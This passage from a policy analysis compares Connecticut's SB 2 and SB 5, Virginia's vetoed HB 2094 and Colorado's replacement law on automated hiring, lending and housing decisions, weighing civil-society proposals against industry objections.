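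SB 2 also gave people no way to refuse an automated assessment. Under CDT's text, anyone could demand "an alternative decision process or accommodation", even if the software played only a part in the decision. CDT argued mainly that disabled people may need an alternative, for example when software cannot transcribe an applicant's speech. CDT cited the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which recommends a right to opt out "where appropriate", but its own draft had no such limit. A large lender or insurer would in effect have had to maintain a second, human process, and CDT did not discuss what that would cost.

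### Audits, repairs and the meaning of discrimination

Under SB 2, a company could write its own impact assessment or pay a contractor to do it, and one assessment could cover "a comparable set" of systems. CDT said vendors had already published misleading assessments, some based on apparently cherry-picked data and others by outside reviewers who saw only part of the relevant data. It wanted an independent auditor with full access to the system to assess each tool in its actual setting before anyone used it. CDT would have disqualified anyone who had helped to build or use the tool, worked for the companies involved or had a financial interest in them. Workday replied that impact assessments are "tried and tested", which does not address CDT's objection about who carries them out.

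New York's experience shows that independent audits are not enough. The audits that Wright and colleagues collected contained 386 impact ratios, which compare a group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group. Only nine were below 0.8, the conventional threshold for a closer look. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The good results may therefore reflect which audits employers chose to publish. CDT's draft partly addressed this by requiring companies to include the results in each applicant's notice, but a company that wrongly claimed an exemption would still send no notice.

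CDT also objected that SB 2 did not require a company to fix a discrimination risk it had found. This was a slight overstatement, because the bill required reasonable care and a programme for eliminating foreseeable risks. But no clause stopped a company from using a tool that had failed its own assessment. CDT proposed adding that the company "shall not deploy the automated decision tool until the risk is mitigated". The proposed text did not define how far a risk had to be reduced to count as mitigated, which would be the main point of dispute for most tools.

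The bill defined algorithmic discrimination as a condition in which a tool "materially increases the risk" of "unjustified differential treatment or impact". CDT noted that neither SB 2 nor existing law defined "unjustified", and feared that courts would develop one standard for machines and another for people. CDT wanted to replace the whole definition with "unlawful discrimination", meaning whatever Connecticut law already prohibited. This would have given judges decades of case law to apply. It might also have narrowed the protection, since the bill's list of protected traits included limited English proficiency, which CDT's version would have covered only as far as existing law did.

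### Enforcement

Only the attorney general could enforce SB 2. CDT thought the attorney general's generalist office might be overburdened and that the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, the state's civil rights agency, had the right expertise. CDT proposed a sentence that would make a deployer's violation a "discriminatory practice" under existing human rights law, so that the commission could act and individuals could sue. It called private suits "by far the most effective way" to hold companies accountable.

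CDT did not ask the committee to delete a separate clause under which SB 2 created no private right of action, so a court might have had to reconcile that clause with the new sentence. The new sentence also applied only to deployers, so a rejected applicant could not have used it against the vendor.

CDT was less accurate about two of the protections for companies. The first was the rebuttable presumption that a company had taken reasonable care if it had complied with the bill's other duties. CDT said this undermined the state's existing discrimination laws, but the presumption applied only when the attorney general sued under SB 2, so an applicant suing under older law would not have faced it. CDT made a stronger argument when it said that a company could qualify for the presumption with a weak notice and an assessment it had written itself. It wanted to replace the presumption with a statement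 that complying with SB 2 was no defence to a claim under any other law.

The other was an affirmative defence, which lets a company escape liability even though it broke the law. CDT described it as available to a company that adopted an untested risk framework, set up a token channel for feedback, or took certain steps against harm. But the Connecticut General Assembly's text required a company to do all of the following: follow a recognised framework, discover the violation through feedback, testing or internal review, fix it within 60 days, and send the attorney general evidence that it had mitigated the harm. CDT wanted to delete the defence entirely. Even with these requirements, there was a case for deleting it, because the people harmed had no say in whether the company had done enough for them.

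For the law's first year, the attorney general would also have had to offer companies 60 days to fix any curable violation before suing. CDT wanted to remove this right to cure, which it considered foreign to discrimination law and unfair to victims. After June 2026, the attorney general could have decided case by case whether to offer the 60 days.

### What Connecticut passed instead

The House placed SB 2 on its calendar on 25 April 2024 and took no further action, according to FastDemocracy. By then the bill had the "substantial factor" test that Rice and colleagues recorded. Maroney brought it back in 2025 with that test and some of what CDT had wanted, including an explanation after an adverse decision and a chance to correct wrong data. EPIC supported the new bill but found new loopholes. The test covered only a factor that "alters the outcome", and EPIC wanted it to also cover one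 that "assists in making" the decision, as CDT had proposed. The bill also exempted any "narrow procedural task", and EPIC warned that an employer might describe résumé screening that way.

State officials disagreed about the 2025 bill. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), the human rights commission strongly supported it, but Daniel O'Keefe, the commissioner for economic development, called its antidiscrimination rules unnecessary and feared that companies would leave the state. He wanted Connecticut to strengthen its existing regulations instead of adding new ones. CDT had also wanted to build on existing law, but with new disclosure duties so that people could use that law. According to an update to BABL AI's *Connecticut Proposes Groundbreaking AI Regulation* (2024), the Senate passed the bill on 14 May 2025 and the House again did not vote.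 The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that Governor Ned Lamont had threatened a veto.

Lamont signed a much narrower measure, SB 5, on 27 May 2026 (Connecticut General Assembly, *Bill History*, 2026). The table compares CDT's proposals with the employment provisions of the enacted text (Connecticut General Assembly, *An Act Concerning Online Safety*, 2026).

| | CDT's proposals for SB 2 (2024) | SB 5 (2026) |
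|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | many sectors | employment only |
| Coverage test | "makes, or assists in making" | "meaningfully alters the outcome" |
| Notice before a decision | characteristics measured, method, data, logic, assessment results | product name, types and sources of data, how the software assesses the data |
| Explanation afterwards | within 14 days | no |
| Right to opt out | yes | no |
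| Independent audit | before use | no |
| Duty to fix a risk before use | yes | no |
| Enforcement | attorney general, human rights commission and individuals | attorney general only |
| Right to cure | no | at the attorney general's discretion, for violations up to the end of 2027 |

SB 5 comes closest to CDT's proposals on notice, which employers must give from October 2027. It also keeps existing discrimination law as the standard, and employers cannot defend themselves against a discrimination complaint by pointing to their software. Another bill before legislators, SB 435, was much closer to CDT's position. It included independent audits, a ban on using tools that failed them until the employer had taken approved corrective action, and a right to sue. LegiPlex's *Connecticut Senate Bill SB00435* (2026) lists a committee report on 17 April as the bill's last action. The Senate passed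 SB 5 four days later.

The Hartford employer would probably have to comply with SB 5, since the score determined which 30 résumés the recruiter opened. Its applicants would learn the product's name and what data it used, which is enough to identify the vendor in a discrimination complaint, but they would not learn why the employer rejected them. Colorado's 2026 law requires a detailed notice within 30 days of an adverse decision, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5*. If the recruiter had skimmed all 400 résumés with the scores alongside, the employer could still conclude that the scores had not meaningfully altered anything and send no notice.

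## Virginia's HB 2094: a narrower bill, vetoed in 2025

Connecticut's SB 2 had more effect in Colorado, whose May 2024 law drew on its text, than in Connecticut. Virginia's HB 2094 was a narrower version of Colorado's law. Scherer thought Colorado's bill had "improved a lot" before it passed but considered it only "right on the border" of acceptable. In May 2024 he told the Center for Democracy & Technology podcast that it still had ambiguous provisions, loopholes and weak enforcement.

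Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to any AI system that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. The bill defined a substantial factor as one that an AI system generates, that can alter the outcome, and that "assists in making" the decision. CDT had proposed that last phrase to Connecticut three months earlier, but without requiring that the factor be able to alter the outcome. Companies had to assess each system every year and tell people about it before a decision. If they refused someone, they had to give reasons and offer a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal.

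### How HB 2094 narrowed Colorado's law

Michelle Maldonado, a Democratic delegate, introduced HB 2094 in January 2025. The final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), covered only systems "specifically intended to autonomously make" a consequential decision or to be a substantial factor in one. Coverage therefore depended on a system's intended use, which a vendor could influence through its marketing, rather than on what the system did once in use, as in Colorado.

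HB 2094 also replaced "assists in making" with a stricter condition, that the company use the software's output as the "principal basis" for the decision. The bill defined this as using the output without human review or involvement "or" without meaningful consideration by a human. It was unclear whether the absence of either was enough or both had to be absent. A recruiter who clicked "approve" without thinking would have taken the employer outside the law only if both had to be absent. The bill required courts to read its protections broadly and its exemptions narrowly, which favours applying the law when either was absent, but companies would have had to choose an interpretation long before any court ruled.

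Suppose the employer with 400 applications were in Richmond instead of Hartford. Nobody opened 370 of the résumés, so the score was the principal basis for those rejections on either reading. But HB 2094 excluded any system intended to perform "a preparatory task to an assessment", and the employer could argue that ranking résumés only prepares for the recruiter's assessment. The bill required companies to prove that they qualified for the exemptions in one section, but that rule did not cover the exclusion for preparatory tasks, which was in the definitions.

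Colorado's law exempted certain technologies, such as spreadsheets, databases and chatbots, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. HB 2094 kept the list of exempt technologies but dropped that exception, so a chatbot that interviewed prospective tenants and recommended some of them to a landlord might have been exempt if its vendor had a policy against discriminatory content.

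The bill protected "consumers", which it defined to exclude anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context", whereas Colorado's definition included every resident. The exclusion's effect on hiring is unclear, because HB 2094 also listed "access to employment" among the decisions it covered. The law firm Ogletree Deakins thought job applicants were ostensibly protected. Existing employees seeking a promotion or facing dismissal had a much weaker case for protection.

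The bill also largely excluded whole industries. It exempted insurers under state supervision, telehealth companies and many uses of AI in health care, and it treated banks as compliant if a regulator's guidance on such systems applied to them. It listed parole among its consequential decisions, but parole boards would have had no duties under the bill because it excluded government bodies.

Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, and companies could withhold trade secrets even from the attorney general's investigators if they explained why. In Colorado, a developer could label documents as trade secrets but still had to hand them over. The Virginia bill's maximum penalty was $1,000 for an ordinary violation and $10,000 for a wilful one. The attorney general could first give a company 45 days to fix the problem.

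### What Scherer and other critics said

Scherer's few known comments on HB 2094 concern politics rather than the bill's text. After the veto, he told Pluribus News (*Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push*, 2025) that short legislative sessions and budget crises had made it hard to pass bills that year. He said "strong" bills were still alive in California, Massachusetts and New York. "I don't think the sands are shifting," he added, "although that's certainly the impression industry has tried to create."

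His explanation does not fit Virginia well, since Maldonado got her bill through both chambers in about six weeks and the governor vetoed it. His forecast was also too optimistic, at least for broad bills. California postponed its bill that September, and Colorado repealed most of its law the following year.

The detailed criticism came from other groups, and CDT did not sign either of their main letters. In a letter by Gedye, Consumer Reports (2025) asked senators to restore Colorado's coverage test and delete the task exclusions. Gedye noted that HB 2094 required notice only when a company used a system "to interact with a consumer", although a renter usually deals with the landlord and never with the software that scores the application. Gedye also wanted developers to test their products for disparate impact and keep any product with an unjustified disparate impact off the market.

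Consumer Reports also feared that a company might comply with the new law while violating older discrimination law, which would confuse juries. A closing clause in the bill, archived as AGORA's *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* (2025), partly addressed this concern. It would have preserved every existing legal claim, but it could not have stopped judges from borrowing the new law's softer standard.

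EPIC (2025) and the Consumer Federation of America asked for similar changes and for individuals to have a right to sue. When the bill passed without these changes, EPIC predicted in *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025) that companies would "self-select out" of it, as they had in New York City. EPIC later said it was pleased by the veto.

### HB 2094 against Scherer's checklist

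In October 2025, seven months after the veto, Gedye and Scherer gave New Mexico legislators a list of what to look for in a bill and what to avoid. Their slides do not mention HB 2094, but one definition they give as a bad example covers only systems that "autonomously make" decisions or that the developer "intended" for that use. HB 2094 contained both ideas. Scherer did not make the comparison in the table.

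| Checklist item | What HB 2094 provided | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Look for: direct notice of a system's purpose, role, data, and what it measures and how | most of this, but data sources only after some refusals, and notice only if the system "interacts" with the person | partly |
| Look for: impact assessments covering civil rights, labour and consumer law | assessments before first use and major updates, covering discrimination and reliability | partly |
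| Look for: an explanation and human review | only if the decision used data the person had not supplied, with review only where practicable | partly |
| Look for: strong enforcement, preferably including private suits | no private suits | no |
| Look for: a broad definition of covered systems | "specifically intended" and "principal basis" | no |
| Avoid: narrow or vague definitions | an ambiguous "principal basis" test and undefined "narrow procedural task" | no |
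| Avoid: disclosure that reveals only that a company uses AI | a description of the traits measured and the method | yes, for those notified |
| Avoid: exemptions for trade secrets and human involvement | both | no |
| Avoid: leaving enforcement to one overstretched official | attorney general only | no |

HB 2094's strongest feature was the detail it required in notices. Companies would have had to explain which characteristics a system measured, how it measured them and why they mattered for the decision, much as CDT had proposed in Connecticut. Colorado required only a "plain language" description of the system. Virginia's notices might therefore have been more informative than Colorado's, but far fewer people would have received them.

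The condition on explanations weakened the bill more than its place deep in the text suggests. A company would have owed a person reasons, a chance to correct errors and an appeal only if it had used personal data that the person had not given it directly. If the Richmond employer's software read only résumés, its rejected applicants would have had none of these rights, even if the employer accepted that the law applied.

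A state fiscal analysis estimated that enforcing the bill would take two more lawyers and an investigator, costing $425,475 a year. Thierer (2025), in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, cited the figure as a sign of growing bureaucracy. The estimate also supports Scherer's worry that the official enforcing the bill would be overstretched, since three people would have had to police hiring, lending and housing software across Virginia.

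### The objection that the bill would cost too much

HB 2094 passed on 20 February 2025, according to WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia* (2025). Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March. In his veto message (Office of the Governor of Virginia, *Governor's Veto*, 2025), he called the bill's framework "burdensome" and "rigid". He argued that the framework could not keep up with a fast-moving industry and would most burden small firms and startups without large legal departments. He wrote that existing laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel already protected consumers, and that the bill would deprive Virginia of jobs, investment and access to new technology. He also said that his administration had helped to launch 10,000 startups and had set safeguards for the state's own use of AI.

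The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had asked for a veto the day before the bill passed. It wanted legislators to rely on existing law and add rules only where they found a gap. It complained that nobody had checked how HB 2094 would fit with the Virginia Human Rights Act, and noted that the bill, unlike the state's data privacy law, had no exemption for small businesses. According to the Chamber's own research, 98% of small businesses used tools that were in some way AI-enabled.

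Thierer argued that only the largest technology companies could afford the lawyers and paperwork. He blamed similar rules for Europe's shortage of large technology firms. He also objected to terms such as "consequential decision" and "substantial factor" because he thought entrepreneurs would have to wait for officials to interpret them. He preferred to amend existing law where necessary, or to copy Utah, where companies can try out AI products under an agreement with the state.

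Neither Thierer nor the Chamber estimated what the bill would cost a typical company, and both complained that the state hadn't either. The 98% figure is little help in estimating that cost, because most AI-enabled tools do not decide who gets a job or a loan, and HB 2094 expressly excluded many everyday ones. Thierer's reference to a "permitting process" does not match the final text, which did not require government approval for any product.

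The complaint that the bill would burden small firms was stronger. A landlord with a few flats who relied on tenant-scoring software would have needed a risk management programme, an impact assessment and a set of notices. Legislators could have fixed this without weakening the bill for large employers, for example by letting small deployers rely on the vendor's assessment and requiring them only to give notice.

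Scherer would agree with Youngkin that discrimination by software is already illegal. But neither the veto message nor the Chamber's letter addressed his point that people cannot use their rights against a system they do not know about. Thierer and the consumer groups were also closer on vague definitions than they seem, because an unclear test for what the law covers can make cautious firms pay for lawyers and let careless firms ignore the law.

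### Why did business oppose bills it had helped to shape?

Much of industry fought these bills, which would be odd if industry had written them to suit itself. AI companies and Colorado's business community "bitterly opposed" Colorado's law from the beginning, according to News From The States. In Virginia, the business lobby attacked a bill that the law firm Faegre Drinker considered more "industry-friendly" than Colorado's (*Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill*, 2025).

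Scherer had noticed the tension in Colorado. He answered that industry had "greater input at the front end" than labour and consumer groups, and then resisted the result anyway. Both can be true, because a company that expects some law to pass has good reason to help write it and equally good reason to try to stop it later. Companies within the industry also have different interests. A vendor such as Workday may want one predictable national standard, while the employers and landlords who buy such software mostly see new duties.

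Companies also kept trying to change Colorado's law after it passed. In December 2024 the software trade group BSA (2024) proposed amendments under which the law's coverage of a system would have depended on the system's intended purpose. HB 2094 took a similar approach within two months, though the resemblance alone does not prove that Virginia borrowed it. Maldonado told Pluribus News that she had tried to balance "competing perspectives that are often diametrically opposed".

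Business opposition counts against the simple claim that industry wanted these bills, but less against Scherer's narrower claim that early access produced weaker wording. It also raises a doubt about the loopholes. If companies could have exempted themselves from HB 2094 as easily as EPIC thought, they had little reason to spend money defeating it. But the Chamber may have feared a strict attorney general or a precedent for other states. It also did not discuss the coverage test in its letter, so the letter is poor evidence of how companies would have read the test in practice.

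### Colorado's replacement law and Virginia's study

Andrews (2025) reported in *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* that HB 2094 had passed by two votes in the Senate and four in the House. Both votes fell far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The House sustained the veto on 2 April, according to VPAP's *High-risk artificial intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties* (2025).

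Colorado legislators delayed their state's law, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, with support from the US Department of Justice. In May, legislators replaced it with SB 26-189, which applies to technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Companies must give notice beforehand and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, describe the software's role in plain language. People can correct wrong data and ask for human review, but only to the extent "commercially reasonable", as the law firm Proskauer noted. The new law dropped the duty of care, risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

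Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic senator who sponsored both laws, blamed technology companies' spending. In Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026), he described the replacement as "whittled down to no testing, no requirements". Governor Jared Polis had convened a working group on the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's recommendation, and it drafted nearly all of the replacement in meetings that were not fully open to the public. A consumer health advocate in the group defended the result as a compromise. Scherer had wanted advocacy groups involved from the first draft, but their involvement here did not produce a stronger law.

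The remaining provisions mostly required disclosure, which Scherer had called the "bare minimum". He does not appear to have commented publicly on SB 26-189. The law's effect will depend partly on rules that the attorney general's office was still drafting in October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the draft went beyond the statute. He asked for at least twelve months to comply, a cost analysis and a narrower presumption about when software materially influences a decision. EPIC and two allied groups asked for stronger rules.

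The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. A court order in the xAI case also bars the attorney general from enforcing any replacement passed in the 2026 session (VanDruff, Schneider and Cahill, 2026, in *AI Regulatory Roundup*). The order lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI need not file that request until the rules are finished.

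Colorado's experience gives some support to the public interest groups that welcomed Virginia's veto. Maldonado had offered to keep improving HB 2094 before it took effect in July 2026. In Colorado, a similar delay gave opponents two years to weaken a stronger law, so HB 2094 might well have been weakened too. But the veto left Virginians with no right to notice.

Maldonado told the law firm Fisher Phillips (2025) that she would return in 2026 with a narrower bill on health care. Virginia enacted HB 797 in 2026, but it came from another Democrat, Cliff Hayes, and is not a successor to her 2025 bill. It concerns independent organisations that would check AI systems for risks of personal injury and property damage, not discrimination. According to the law firm Williams Mullen (2026), the final version only requires a legislative commission to study how credible such schemes are and report by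 1 November 2026.
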